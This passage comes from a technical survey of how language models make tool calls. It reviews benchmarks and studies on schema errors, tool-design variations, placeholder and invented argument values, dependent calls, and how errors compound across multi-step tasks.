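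Large models have these problems too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a far larger open-weight model, has a reputation for good tool calling, but according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, users needed a copy with an updated chat template for it to work best on vLLM. Moonshot, which calls publishing a model's parameters "only half the battle" in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, later released a checker for other companies' installations of its models.

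### How often calls break the schema

Once the parser can read a call, the next question is whether the call fits the tool's declaration. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, measured this with TravelBench, a set of 1,100 real requests from users of Alibaba's map service. Models had ten tools, including place search, route planning and train schedules. The test environment checked every call for validity and for values that broke other rules of the schema, and it returned any error to the model, which could try again. These are the percentages of calls with errors:

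| Model | Conversations with follow-up questions | Single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3 | 49.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.8 | 5.8 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| Ministral 3 14B, reasoning version | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 15.4 | 18.0 |

Model family matters far more than size here. The two Llama models had similar error rates, although one is more than twenty times larger. Qwen3 4B broke the schema about as rarely as GPT-5.1, and its reasoning version did so less often. A typical Llama mistake was giving a place's name when the tool required its latitude and longitude.

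The Llama figures leave out calls that the parser could not read, which Cheng, Hu and colleagues say were frequent for Llama and Gemma models. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable results. The researchers attribute these problems to the Llama 3 family's lack of built-in tool calling, but Llama 3.2 3B returned proper tool calls on Ollama in Tang and Zheng's work. Some of the Llama models' errors may therefore come from the setup. The Qwen3 figures are more reliable because the parser could read every call, and two Qwen3 models of 30 billion parameters got nearly the same overall scores under a second tool-calling framework.

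A low error rate is also weak evidence that the model did the job. Qwen3 4B without reasoning scored 42.5 out of 100 on single requests, against 73.8 for GPT-5.1.

### The same tools in 32 versions

TravelBench uses one set of tools, so it cannot show how much a model's errors depend on the tools' design. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the tasks fixed and rewriting the tools. They created 168 actions across 12 areas of household and personal technology, such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums. Each of the 2,748 requests needs one to six of these actions.

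They then changed the tools in nine ways. The effect on a tool called `set_thermostat`, which takes a zone, a mode and a temperature, shows how each one works:

| Change | What happens to `set_thermostat` |
|---|---|
| Merge | It becomes one option in a single tool, `execute`, which takes the name of the operation as an argument. |
| Split | It becomes several tools, such as one for heating and one for cooling. |
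| Nest | Its three arguments move inside one object called `options`. |
| Rename | It becomes `climate_set_thermostat`, or a meaningless code such as `fn_1748c5`. |
| Strip descriptions | The explanatory text disappears. |
| Reorder | The temperature comes first in the list of arguments. |
| Transaction | The model opens a transaction, sets each argument in a separate call, and then confirms: five calls for one action. |
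| Reference resolution | The model first exchanges "upstairs" for a reference code and then passes the code. |
| Schema discovery | The model asks which actions exist and what arguments they take, and then calls a general `invoke` tool. |

Variations on these changes gave 31 new versions, or 32 with the original. Before testing any model, Liu and colleagues ran the correct calls through every version to confirm that they carried out the same actions and led to the same final state. Any difference in a model's score between versions must therefore come from how the tools are presented. They tested nine open-weight models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on all 32 versions, and two closed models, GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, on 13.

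Success ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on the model and the version. Surface changes to a tool did little harm, and nesting, reordering and removing descriptions each moved every model's score by at most 4 points. Splitting tools was also mostly harmless, even when it produced ten times as many. Merging all the tools in an area into one lowered the nine models' scores by a median of 19 points, and the results depended heavily on the details of the merged tool.

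Liu and colleagues compared three ways for a merged tool to take its arguments. The flat form lists every argument of every operation side by side, with the operation's name in front. The nested form has the operation's name and one shared object for the arguments. The union form has a separate object for each operation, and the model fills in only the one it wants. This table gives the original score in percent and the change in percentage points:

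| Model | Original tools | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 77 | −41 | −45 | −74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53 | −17 | −19 | −36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | −5 | −28 | −24 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 79 | −79 | −55 | −3 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83 | −3 | −58 | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83 | −6 | −60 | −47 |
| Qwen3.5 27B (mid-size) | 84 | −1 | −64 | −2 |

No form worked well for every model. Gemma 4 12B never succeeded with the flat form, but the union form barely affected it. Qwen3 4B did worse with the union form than with the other two. The nested form resembles how the Model Context Protocol wraps a tool's name and arguments, yet it lowered even the Qwen3.5 models' scores by about 60 points.

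How actions are grouped into merged tools also affects performance. When Liu and colleagues merged all 168 actions into 12 tools, Llama 3.1 8B scored 46 points higher when each tool covered one area than when the actions were grouped at random. Giving the tools informative names instead of neutral ones such as "group_01" made almost no difference to the model's score.

Transactions and schema discovery, two changes that spread an action over several calls, were the hardest for most older models. Qwen3 4B fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery. The Qwen3.5 models coped with both. The models could often follow these procedures in isolation. On simple one-action instructions, Qwen3 4B handled transactions correctly 97% of the time, but it often failed when a longer request needed several actions. Reference resolution also adds a call, but some models did at least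 as well with it as with the original tools.

The closed models were also affected, and both varied by 32 points between versions. They had the most trouble when Liu and colleagues showed them all 168 actions at once.

The made-up tasks could exaggerate these effects, so Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On BFCL, Qwen3 4B scored 33% with the original tools and 3% or less with either fully merged tools or schema discovery. The mid-size Qwen3.5 27B fell from 73% to 6% with fully merged tools but did not drop with schema discovery. The models got no error messages or second tries in these runs, which makes the losses larger than they would be in a harness that provides them. τ²-bench has only 50 airline tasks, and most differences on them were small enough to be due to chance.

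### Habit or misunderstanding

A model that fails with a merged tool may not understand what to do, or it may choose the right action but write it in the wrong form. To tell these failures apart, Liu and colleagues reran the tests with a harness that accepted calls that broke the schema but clearly corresponded to one of the original actions. The harness carried out the intended actions instead of rejecting the calls.

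For example, the merged tool requires a call to `execute` with `set_thermostat` as the operation, but many models called `set_thermostat` directly. That call fails under the normal rule and sets the thermostat under the lenient rule.

With fully merged tools, the lenient rule raised Qwen3 4B's success by 38 points to about 74%, close to its 77% with the original tools. Qwen2.5 7B gained 24 points, recovering its whole loss. The mid-size Qwen3 30B gained 69 points, from 7% to about 76%. These models failed because they kept making calls as if each action had its own tool, even after error messages, and not because they misread the requests or picked the wrong actions or values.

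This does not explain all the losses. Gemma 4 12B scored zero with the flat merged tool and gained nothing from the lenient rule, because it kept retrying or asking questions without committing to an action. Failures in transactions were mostly real mistakes, such as a model writing to a transaction it had never opened. Leniency can also lower scores. Qwen2.5 14B scored 13 points lower on one version when the harness carried out its malformed calls than when the harness rejected them and let the model correct itself.

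The direct calls to `set_thermostat` also show that a model's habits about the form of a call can be separate from its habits about tool names. The merged schema lists `set_thermostat` among its operations, so the model did not have to invent or remember the name. It probably read the name there and used it in the wrong place, just as Llama 3.1 8B took `check_password_strength` from the programming problem.

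Other invented names do seem to come from training. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, argue that when a tool has an unfamiliar name, small models fall back on the naming conventions they have seen most often. Their best evidence is that replacing the original names with ones the model itself tends to produce cut Llama 3.1 8B's calls to plausible but nonexistent tools by 80% on MetaTool, a test of choosing among 199 tools. Many of MetaTool's original names are brand names that reveal little about the tool's purpose, such as "Figlet" for a program that turns text into large decorative letters. On τ-bench, whose tool names are more descriptive, renaming cut such errors only from 115 to 98.

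Liu and colleagues' renaming results also suggest that names are only part of the cause. Replacing tool names with codes such as `fn_1748c5` halved Qwen2.5 7B's score, from 54% to 27%, but lowered the other models' scores by at most 3 points and did not lower Qwen2.5 32B's at all. The tools kept their descriptions, and most models could evidently choose from those. Unfamiliar names are therefore a serious problem mainly for smaller and older models, and a worse one when the descriptions are poor or the list of tools is long.

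The habit of calling a separate tool for each action affects more models, and explaining the rules does not always overcome it. The warning in Wang and Sang's schema made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 8B. When they had the serving software block any output that broke the schema, the wrong tool names disappeared and the model solved 61 of 100 programming problems, up from 44, so it could often do the work once it could not write the wrong call. Training changes these habits, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments it fixed calls to a version of the tools only when the training data included that version.

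### A habit that grew stronger in larger models

A lack of capability doesn't seem to be the only cause of these faults, since newer models can make more of them than older ones. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) describes a case from July 2026 that he investigated in Pi, a coding agent. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with two fields, `oldText` and `newText`. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added a field that the schema doesn't have, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `oldText2`, and Pi rejected the call. Older Claude models did not do this.

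The replacement text was correct in every rejected call that Ronacher inspected, so the models had done the hard part of the edit. The errors appeared in some long sessions, after the model had read files and worked out a problem, but not when he gave a model a fresh request to edit a file. In one user's session, about 20% of Opus 4.8's edits failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation halved the failure rate, and turning on Anthropic's strict mode, which appears to stop the model from writing fields outside the schema, eliminated the failures.

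Ronacher's explanation is that Anthropic probably trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding agent, or something similar. Claude Code's edit tool has a simpler layout, with one old text, one new text and an optional setting to replace every occurrence. Its software also silently drops unknown fields and accepts alternative names for known ones, so a model that trains there can add a stray field and still get full reward for the edit. The model may also learn that edits often have one more optional field, and make up a name for it in Pi, where no such field exists. That would explain why the invented names varied so much.

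The explanation is a guess about private training, based on reading Claude Code's compressed program files. The failure rate comes from one user's sessions with one tool. Ronacher did not test Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest public model line. The OpenAI Codex models he tested showed no such errors.

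## Placeholder, invented and misplaced argument values

Pi rejects an edit that contains a field its schema doesn't have, so the error is visible. A wrong value in a permitted field is harder to catch because the harness runs the call and the model continues with the result.

### Where each value should come from

Every argument in a correct call has a source, and *SAP* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) labels each argument with its source when generating training conversations. A value can be new in the user's latest message, or come from an earlier message or the result of an earlier call. It can also belong to the system's starting state, such as a saved address, which the model can learn only from a lookup or from the user. A fifth label marks a value for which the generator had to find another source because the planned one was unusable.

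A model at work has two more options. It can leave out an optional argument and let the tool's default apply, or it can ask the user. These are the proper sources in the car-rental task:

| Argument | Proper source |
|---|---|
| `pick_up_lat`, `pick_up_lon` | the result of `Search_Car_Location` |
| `pick_up_date`, `drop_off_date` | the user's request, rewritten in the form 2026-12-14 |
| `driver_age` | the user's words, if they mention an age; otherwise leave it out, and the tool assumes 30 |
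| vehicle id | the first available car in the result of `Search_Car_Rentals` |
| search key | the same result |

If the user had not mentioned a return date, no source would supply `drop_off_date`, and the model should ask for it before searching.

Many values also have to change form between the source and the call. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) calls this step canonicalization. ToolSandbox is Apple's simulated phone assistant, with 34 tools for tasks such as messages, reminders and weather, and 1,032 test scenarios in which GPT-4o plays the user. A model can turn "$" into the currency code USD unaided, but it can't turn "this Friday" into a date without looking up today's date. In one transcript, GPT-4 needed the time for 5 p.m. next Friday and added 6 days and 16 hours to the current time without checking what day it was.

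GPT-4o scored 76.6 out of 100 on the scenarios that need such conversions. Two 7-billion-parameter models, Hermes 2 Pro and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, scored 19.9 and 6.1. Conversion errors only partly explain those low scores, because both models often failed to recognise that they should call a tool.

### Missing and misread sources

A model gives an argument the wrong value either because it has no source for the value and uses a placeholder or invents one, or because it misreads the source and makes a copying or conversion error.

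| Error | Example in the car-rental task | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | "vehicle_id_here" as the vehicle id, because the model has not yet searched for cars | The site finds no such car. |
| Plausible invention | A made-up nine-digit vehicle id | An error, or the price of a different car |
| Wrong field or item copied | The second car's id, or the vehicle id in the slot for the search key | The wrong price, or an error |
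| Wrong type or unit | A longitude of 2.33, from 2°33′ east, which is 2.55 in decimal degrees | Cars about 16 kilometres too far west |

Only a type error, such as "thirty" for the driver's age, would violate the schema. Among the other errors, the placeholder is the easiest to catch, since a developer can search for strings like "_here" and a real site is likely to reject them. The wrong longitude is probably the hardest to catch, because the search still returns real cars.

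*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a test of phone assistants based on the functions of popular apps, includes transcripts of several such errors. In one, the user asked to share a taxi ride and said the time was in a Facebook message. The model filled in the time correctly but also entered Facebook as the channel for sharing, although the user had not specified one. In another, the user got directions from People's Square to a Shanghai airport and then asked about a different destination. The model changed the destination but dropped the starting point.

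A value can also be out of date. If the car-rental user moves the trip back a day, the conversation contains two pick-up dates, and only the second one given is right. Wang and colleagues measured how far models got through a conversation before their first error. When the user changed values after a call had already run, GPT-4o's score fell from 68% to 56%, Qwen2.5 7B's from 52% to 42% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 43% to 35%. When the user corrected a value before the call, the two small models' scores fell by 4 to 5 points and GPT-4o's did not fall.

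The tool's description can cause errors too. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, started from 600 runs for each of four models and changed one thing at a time. When they put the wrong data types in the tool descriptions, 20% to 24% of each model's runs had values that didn't match the original specification. Most of their other changes caused this error in less than 4% of runs.

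### Dependent calls in a single turn

Many models can write several calls in one turn, which saves time when the calls are independent. But if a model writes all three car-rental calls at once, the vehicle id doesn't exist yet, because the second call returns it. The ordinary call format has no way to refer to another call's result, so the model writes a placeholder or makes up an id.

The first two calls might still work this way if the model already knows the airport's coordinates. Lu and colleagues found that larger models tended to recall the coordinates of famous places, while smaller ones looked them up. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes the same shortcut in models that write their calls as a script. The model puts both calls in one script and uses its own knowledge to fill in the value that the second call should take from the first. That can work for coordinates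 but not for a search key.

ToolSandbox also tests for a related mistake, sending two calls together when one depends on a change the other makes. For example, if the phone's mobile service is off and the user wants to send a text, the model must turn the service on before sending the message. If it sends both calls together, the result on a real phone might depend on which finishes first, so ToolSandbox makes the dependent call fail whenever it detects such a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus often sent dependent calls together, and they scored 69.2 and 74.5 on these scenarios, below the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo (82.6) and Claude 3 Sonnet (84.5).

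This cause of placeholders may therefore matter less for small models than for large ones. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes small open models as making one call per turn even when a short program would do. The paper's training data includes a notation that lets a model write dependent calls together without guessing. An argument can hold a reference such as `$2.cars[0].vehicle_id`, which the harness replaces with the real value once the second call has returned. The notation can only pick out a value from an earlier result, so a calculation still needs another turn.

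Models also put wrong values into calls that depend on earlier results, even when they can wait for each result. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues, 2025) tested seven large models, including GPT-5, on chains of invented functions that return random three-digit numbers, so no model could know a result in advance. Most models formatted their calls correctly but often filled in wrong or outdated values. When given a wrong input, the functions returned a random wrong number instead of an error, so the model got no sign of its mistake.

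### How often models fill the gap

Published rates for literal placeholders in small chat models are scarce, because most studies count "vehicle_id_here" together with every other wrong value. The closest measurements for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters come from Wang and colleagues' tests in late 2024. In 1,098 conversations, the user began with an incomplete request and then supplied the missing values one at a time. The model had to write a call after each message and leave blank anything the user had not yet given. This table shows how often, in percent, models filled in arguments that should have been blank:

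| Model | First message, values missing | Last message, all values given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.7 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| Ministral 8B | 52.5 | 18.1 |
| Hammer 2.1 7B (trained for tool calls) | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| ToolACE 8B (trained for tool calls) | 29.6 | 25.5 |
| xLAM 7B (trained for tool calls) | 47.2 | 18.1 |

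When argument values were missing, the three small chat models filled them in three to six times as often as GPT-4o. Training for tool calls did not reliably help, since xLAM 7B, which had such training, did worse than two of the chat models. The rates include both fairly harmless additions, such as a limit of ten results on a search for an email, and serious ones. In one transcript, a user who wanted to check airline points gave the name Bob but no ID number, and the model entered "123456789".

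Xiong and colleagues deleted one value from each user's request and let the model continue. ToolLLaMA-v2, a 2023 tool-calling model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then filled in values that departed from the task in 55% of runs. GPT-4o mini did so in about 51%. But GPT-4o mini also departed from the task in 20% of runs after the researchers merely renamed the fields in a tool's results, compared with under 1% for ToolLLaMA-v2. The missing value therefore explains nearly all of ToolLLaMA-v2's errors. Some runs still succeeded because the rest of the request implied the deleted value, or because the model found another tool that could look it up.

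Large models also make many errors of this kind. In *CONFETTI* (2025), a test built on long conversations with more than 80 tools, 72.4% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's arguments were rated valid, even counting only calls that were otherwise valid. The figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 59.2%.

ToolSandbox tests whether models invent argument values by withholding a tool that the task needs. In one scenario, the model needs the current time but has no tool to get it, so any call to the tool that calculates time differences must contain a made-up time. GPT-4 made such a call, which sets the score for the scenario to zero. On scenarios with a withheld tool, GPT-4o scored 42.0 and GPT-3.5 Turbo 22.3, while Mistral 7B scored 76.8, the highest of all 13 models. But Mistral 7B seldom invented arguments because it seldom made a proper tool call. It scored only 9.5 on tasks that need several calls, and it often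 wrote program code when it should have called a tool.

### Why a model guesses instead of asking

Telling models not to guess isn't enough to stop them. The ToolSandbox prompt opens with "Don't make assumptions about what values to plug into functions", but GPT-4 still made up the time. Wang and colleagues' prompt also forbids made-up values and gives an example with blanks, yet Ministral 8B still filled more than half. Newer tests use longer instructions, such as the prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which lists what a model must never invent, including ids, dates and amounts, and limits it to values from the user's request and earlier results.

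Kovalenko and Redchych, drawing on earlier research, trace the guessing to how models learn. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text, and in nearly all the calls it sees, an argument's name is followed by a value rather than a blank or a question. Dummy values are also common in programming documentation, which may be why a model without an id writes "vehicle_id_here" instead of an empty string.

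Training examples can reinforce the habit. Tian and colleagues measured how many arguments in public training sets depend on an earlier turn of the conversation, and how many turns back each value came from. Both numbers were low in ToolACE and APIGen-MT, two widely used sets. The researchers argue that a model trained on such data learns to make up references, reuse old values from the user, and invent a substitute when an earlier call fails. Some data generators now discard conversations with such values, and *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (2026) uses a judge model to look for arguments that are "hallucinated or placeholders".

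It is hard to teach a model to ask for missing information, even when the prompt tells it to. Kovalenko and Redchych's system prompt included this instruction, but none of the models they trained learned to ask in test tasks that named a contact ambiguously. This may be partly because the model has to choose between a call and a question. Wang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5 7B to ask for missing values itself, and another to write a call with blanks and leave the question to the surrounding software. The second version completed 84 of 100 new conversations, compared with 68 for the first.

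### ParamBench

Most tests of tool use score the choice of tool and its arguments together. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) introduce ParamBench, a benchmark that scores only the arguments. It gives the model the right tool, the user's instruction and the results of earlier calls. It has 1,022 calls to 81 tools for managing cloud networks. Some come from checked records of a working agent, and Yu and colleagues generated the rest from the tools' schemas. They also use the benchmark to test a probe that predicts from a model's internal activations whether an argument value will be right.

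They identify three things that make arguments hard to fill:

- **Nesting:** a value may sit inside a list, inside an object, inside another list. The model must put the right value at the right depth.
- **Fields that depend on each other:** a network route needs the id of its next stop only if the type of that stop is a router interface. The schema often explains such rules only in the text of its descriptions.
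- **Values from earlier calls:** an earlier result may have dozens of fields, and the model has to find the right one, as it does with the vehicle id.

Four numbers describe each call: the depth of nesting (*d*), the number of fields that depend on another field (*c*), the number of values taken from earlier results (*t*), and how deep those values sit in the results (*e*). A fixed rule then assigns the first level whose condition holds:

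| Level | Condition | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d* = 0, *c* = 0, *t* = 0 | 102 |
| 2 | *d* ≤ 1, *c* = 0, *t* ≤ 1, *e* = 0 | 198 |
| 3 | *d* ≤ 2, *c* = 0 | 208 |
| 4 | *d* ≤ 3, *c* ≥ 1 | 256 |
| 5 | anything else | 258 |

In the car-rental task, `Search_Car_Location` would be level 1, because its only argument comes from the user. `Get_Packages` would be level 3, because it takes two values from an earlier result.

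The rule makes grading consistent, but the levels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Values from earlier calls affect only the first two levels, so a flat call that needs ten such values is still level 3. At a nesting depth of three, a call with a dependent field is level 4 and a call without one is level 5, which seems backwards.

Yu and colleagues' level 5 example doesn't fit the rule either. A user reports slow queries on a database and wants performance curves for 03:00 to 09:00 Beijing time. The model must take the database's id from an earlier result, choose three metric names that match the symptoms, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day. All four arguments are plain strings, so the rule would make this level 3, or level 4 if one field depends on another. The call is hard because the model has to reason to find the right values, and none of the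 four numbers measures that well.

### Valid calls with wrong values

In a preliminary audit of seven frontier models, Yu and colleagues found that only 2.1% of failed calls broke the schema. The other 97.9% were valid calls with wrong values, so a harness that checks only the schema would miss them. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) reports a similar pattern in test scenarios that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote for seven sets of tools. According to two judge models from different companies, wrong values were the most common argument fault by a factor of four to five.

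The 2.1% figure is a share of failures, so it doesn't measure how often the frontier models failed. It also can't be applied directly to small models, which often fail before their argument values matter. These results are from ParamBench's test set, with no examples in the prompt. Unlike exact match, the field score (F1) gives partial credit for each correct argument.

| Model | Exact match (%) | Field score (%) |
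|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 6.8 | 30.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, base | 14.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 14.7 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, own tool-call format | 25.9 | 75.3 |
| Hammer 2.1 7B | 34.8 | 78.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.4 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.4 | 76.2 |

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to converse or use tools. Yu and colleagues report that such models often can't produce well-formed arguments, and Llama 3.1 8B's field score of 0.8 is hard to explain otherwise. Few developers would deploy a base model as an agent, so the base-model rows overstate the format problem. Qwen3 8B, in its own tool-call format, and Hammer 2.1 7B both had tool training and got about as many fields right as the frontier models. Their remaining errors on this test are probably mostly wrong values too.

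*Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues, 2025) found that five other small models, of 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters, struggled with the required output format itself. All five were strong at writing code for their size, but they date from 2023 and 2024. On Alibaba's map-service requests, Llama 3.2 3B broke the schema far more often than Qwen3 4B, so the share of failures that a schema check can catch must vary widely between small models.

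Even a frontier model's score depends on how it is tested. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on calls from BFCL without examples in the prompt, it scored 5.7%, because most of its replies could not be read as calls. With three examples, it scored 61.6%.

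## Tasks in which one call depends on another

In a full task, unlike in ParamBench, the model has to get the results of earlier calls itself, so a wrong value in one call can make the input to the next one wrong.

### The car-rental task as a graph

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, represent a task as a directed acyclic graph: a set of points with one-way arrows between them, in which no path leads back to its start. Each point is a call, and each arrow leads from a call to one that depends on its result. The car-rental task has three points and two arrows:

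```
Search_Car_Location
        |
        |  latitude, longitude
        v
Search_Car_Rentals
        |
        |  vehicle id, search key
        v
Get_Packages
```

Values that the user supplies need no arrows. A call can run only after every call that points to it has returned, so only one order is possible here. If the user wanted package prices for three different cars, three arrows would leave `Search_Car_Rentals`, and the model could make the three `Get_Packages` calls in parallel. A taxi quote might need the locations of both a hotel and an airport, so two arrows would point to the quote call. When an earlier result determines which call comes next, as in AgentFloor's branching tier, nobody can draw the whole graph in advance.

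Cheng and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B's turn accuracy fell as the longest chain of dependent calls grew. Accuracy was also lower when one call fed several others than when the calls formed a simple chain.

### How errors compound

The multiplication that gives a 73% chance for three calls at 90% each works for any number of calls. If a model gets each call right with probability *p*, provided that every earlier call was right, then each further call multiplies the chance by *p* again. Over *T* calls:

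P(all *T* calls right) = *p*ᵀ

These are the resulting chances of a perfect run, in percent:

| Chance of a correct call | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 51 | 33 | 17 |
| 90 | 73 | 59 | 43 |
| 95 | 86 | 77 | 66 |
| 99 | 97 | 95 | 92 |

A model that gets 95% of calls right is 5 points ahead of a 90% model on a single call, 13 points ahead over three calls, and 23 points ahead over eight. To complete eight-call tasks 90% of the time, a model must get 98.7% of its calls right.

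### Scores on travel bookings

Zhong and colleagues published both call accuracy and task completion for ComplexFuncBench in January 2025, so the formula can be compared with real results. The "predicted" column below shows each model's call accuracy raised to the power 5.07, the average number of calls per task. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Calls right | Tasks completed, predicted | Tasks completed, actual | Car-rental tasks completed |
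|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.3 | 31 | 61.0 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6 | 33 | 60.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.3 | 6 | 40.1 | 48.7 |
| GLM-4 9B | 28.0 | 0.2 | 9.4 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.2 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Every model except Llama 3.1 8B completes far more tasks than the formula predicts.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the errors of four large models by type. Wrong argument values made up a large share of the errors for all four, reaching 78.8% for Qwen2.5 72B. They did not publish the same breakdown for the small models, but they say the Llama 3.1 models call functions out of order and invent many values.

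Newer small models do better on these tasks. In March 2026 Cheng and colleagues measured a turn accuracy of 34.4% for Qwen3 8B and 13.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen3 8B reached 52.6% on car rentals but only 25.4% on hotels and 27.6% on tasks that combine several kinds of booking. Turn accuracy also credits partly completed tasks, so these figures are not comparable with the completion rates in the table.

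### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every call in every task, that the model never repairs an error, and that it never stops early.

Part of the gap in the table probably arises because call accuracy seems to treat a call as wrong if an earlier error kept the model from reaching it, so the true *p* is higher than the call accuracy. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and the same number of errors causes fewer tasks to fail when the errors are concentrated in a few hard tasks. Suppose a model gets every call right on half of its tasks and 80% of calls right on the other half. Its average is 90%, but it would complete 58% of eight-call tasks, compared with the 43% that the formula gives.

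*E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in real software products, shows this clustering across repeated attempts. Kimi K3, the best model in the July results, solved 73.8% of tasks on average over three attempts. If every attempt had that same chance of success, the model would solve 40% of tasks all three times and 98% at least once. The actual figures were 58.8% and 87.6%, so the model consistently solved some tasks and failed others.

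One mistake in a run may cause several errors. For example, choosing the wrong tool near the start may lead to a wrong argument later. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) therefore traces each visible error back to its earliest cause.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, add recovery to the calculation. They check each call in a run for whether the tool can execute it, and then split the successes into two groups:

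P(success) = *q* × *s* + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Here *q* is the share of runs in which every call can execute, *s* is the success rate of those runs, and *r* is the success rate of the runs with at least one invalid call. The compounding formula corresponds to *s* = 1 and *r* = 0.

In one test by Rezaeian and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick wrote and then followed an unchecked plan on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. Only 10 runs had no invalid call, and all 10 succeeded. Of the other 190, 138 also succeeded, so the overall success rate was 74%. Without the plan, 37% of the same model's runs had no invalid call, but it recovered in only 1% of the rest, and its overall success rate was 27%. Recovery evidently depends on the harness as well as the model. The researchers tested only large models, and their check does not catch valid calls with wrong values.

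*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a test of long tasks, found no significant correlation between how often a model's calls raised errors and how many tasks it completed. The paper suggests that error messages may help models understand how a tool works. However, most models did worse in runs with errors than in runs without.

Early stopping, by contrast, lowers the chance of success. If a model with *p* = 0.9 also has a 5% chance of stopping after each call, its chance of finishing eight calls correctly falls from 43% to 30%.

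### Writing all the calls in one reply

*NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024) tests dependent calls in a harder way, by having the model write the whole sequence in one reply before any call runs. The model labels each call so that later calls can refer to its result. One question asks for the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet wide. The correct sequence finds the area of the square, divides it by 2, divides that by pi and takes the square root, and each step after the first refers to the label of the step before it. The benchmark has more than 1,800 tasks. The mathematics tasks need 5.1 calls on average, and the programming tasks need 2.1.

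GPT-4o wrote 28% of whole sequences correctly, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote 29% correctly when the prompt contained three examples. Both got the final answer right more often, 60% of the time, because a different sequence can lead to the same answer. With three examples, Llama 3.1 8B got 16% of sequences and 11% of answers right, and Hammer 2.0 7B got 22% of sequences and 25% of answers right. ToolACE 8B scored zero on both, despite its training for tool calls. The four best models got about 75% of answers right when a task had a single dependency, but far fewer when it had two or more.

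Some of the difficulty comes from the label notation, which none of the open models had trained on, as far as Basu and colleagues know. When they let models make one call at a time and see the result, Mixtral 8x22B's share of right answers rose from 7% to 30%. But DeepSeek-V3 gained only 3 points, and Hammer 2.0 7B fell from 16% to 7%, so the notation does not explain all of the difficulty.

In August 2026 Popescu and colleagues published newer scores. Qwen3 8B wrote 24.6% of sequences correctly and got 34.5% of answers right, while Qwen3 4B scored 19.6% and 29.2%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 3.0% and 7.3%, lower than in Basu and colleagues' three-example test, so the two papers' set-ups probably differ. Popescu and colleagues also tested Ouro 2.6B, which runs the same layers several times for each token it writes. Ouro has about a third as many parameters as Qwen3 8B, but after fine-tuning on tool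 calls it got slightly more answers right, at 37.1%.

### Calls made before their inputs exist

A model that works one call at a time can still make the calls in the wrong order. Qian, Su and colleagues (2025), in *CostBench*, measured this with 381 travel-planning tasks. Every tool takes particular types of data and returns another, so the environment can reject a call whose input does not exist yet. These are the failed calls of seven of the ten models:

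| Model | Input did not exist yet | Wrong tool name or arguments | Failed calls as a share of all calls (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 11 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0 | 19 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 347 | 19 | 32.5 |
| GPT-4o | 318 | 1 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 314 | 6 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53 | 0 | 5.0 |

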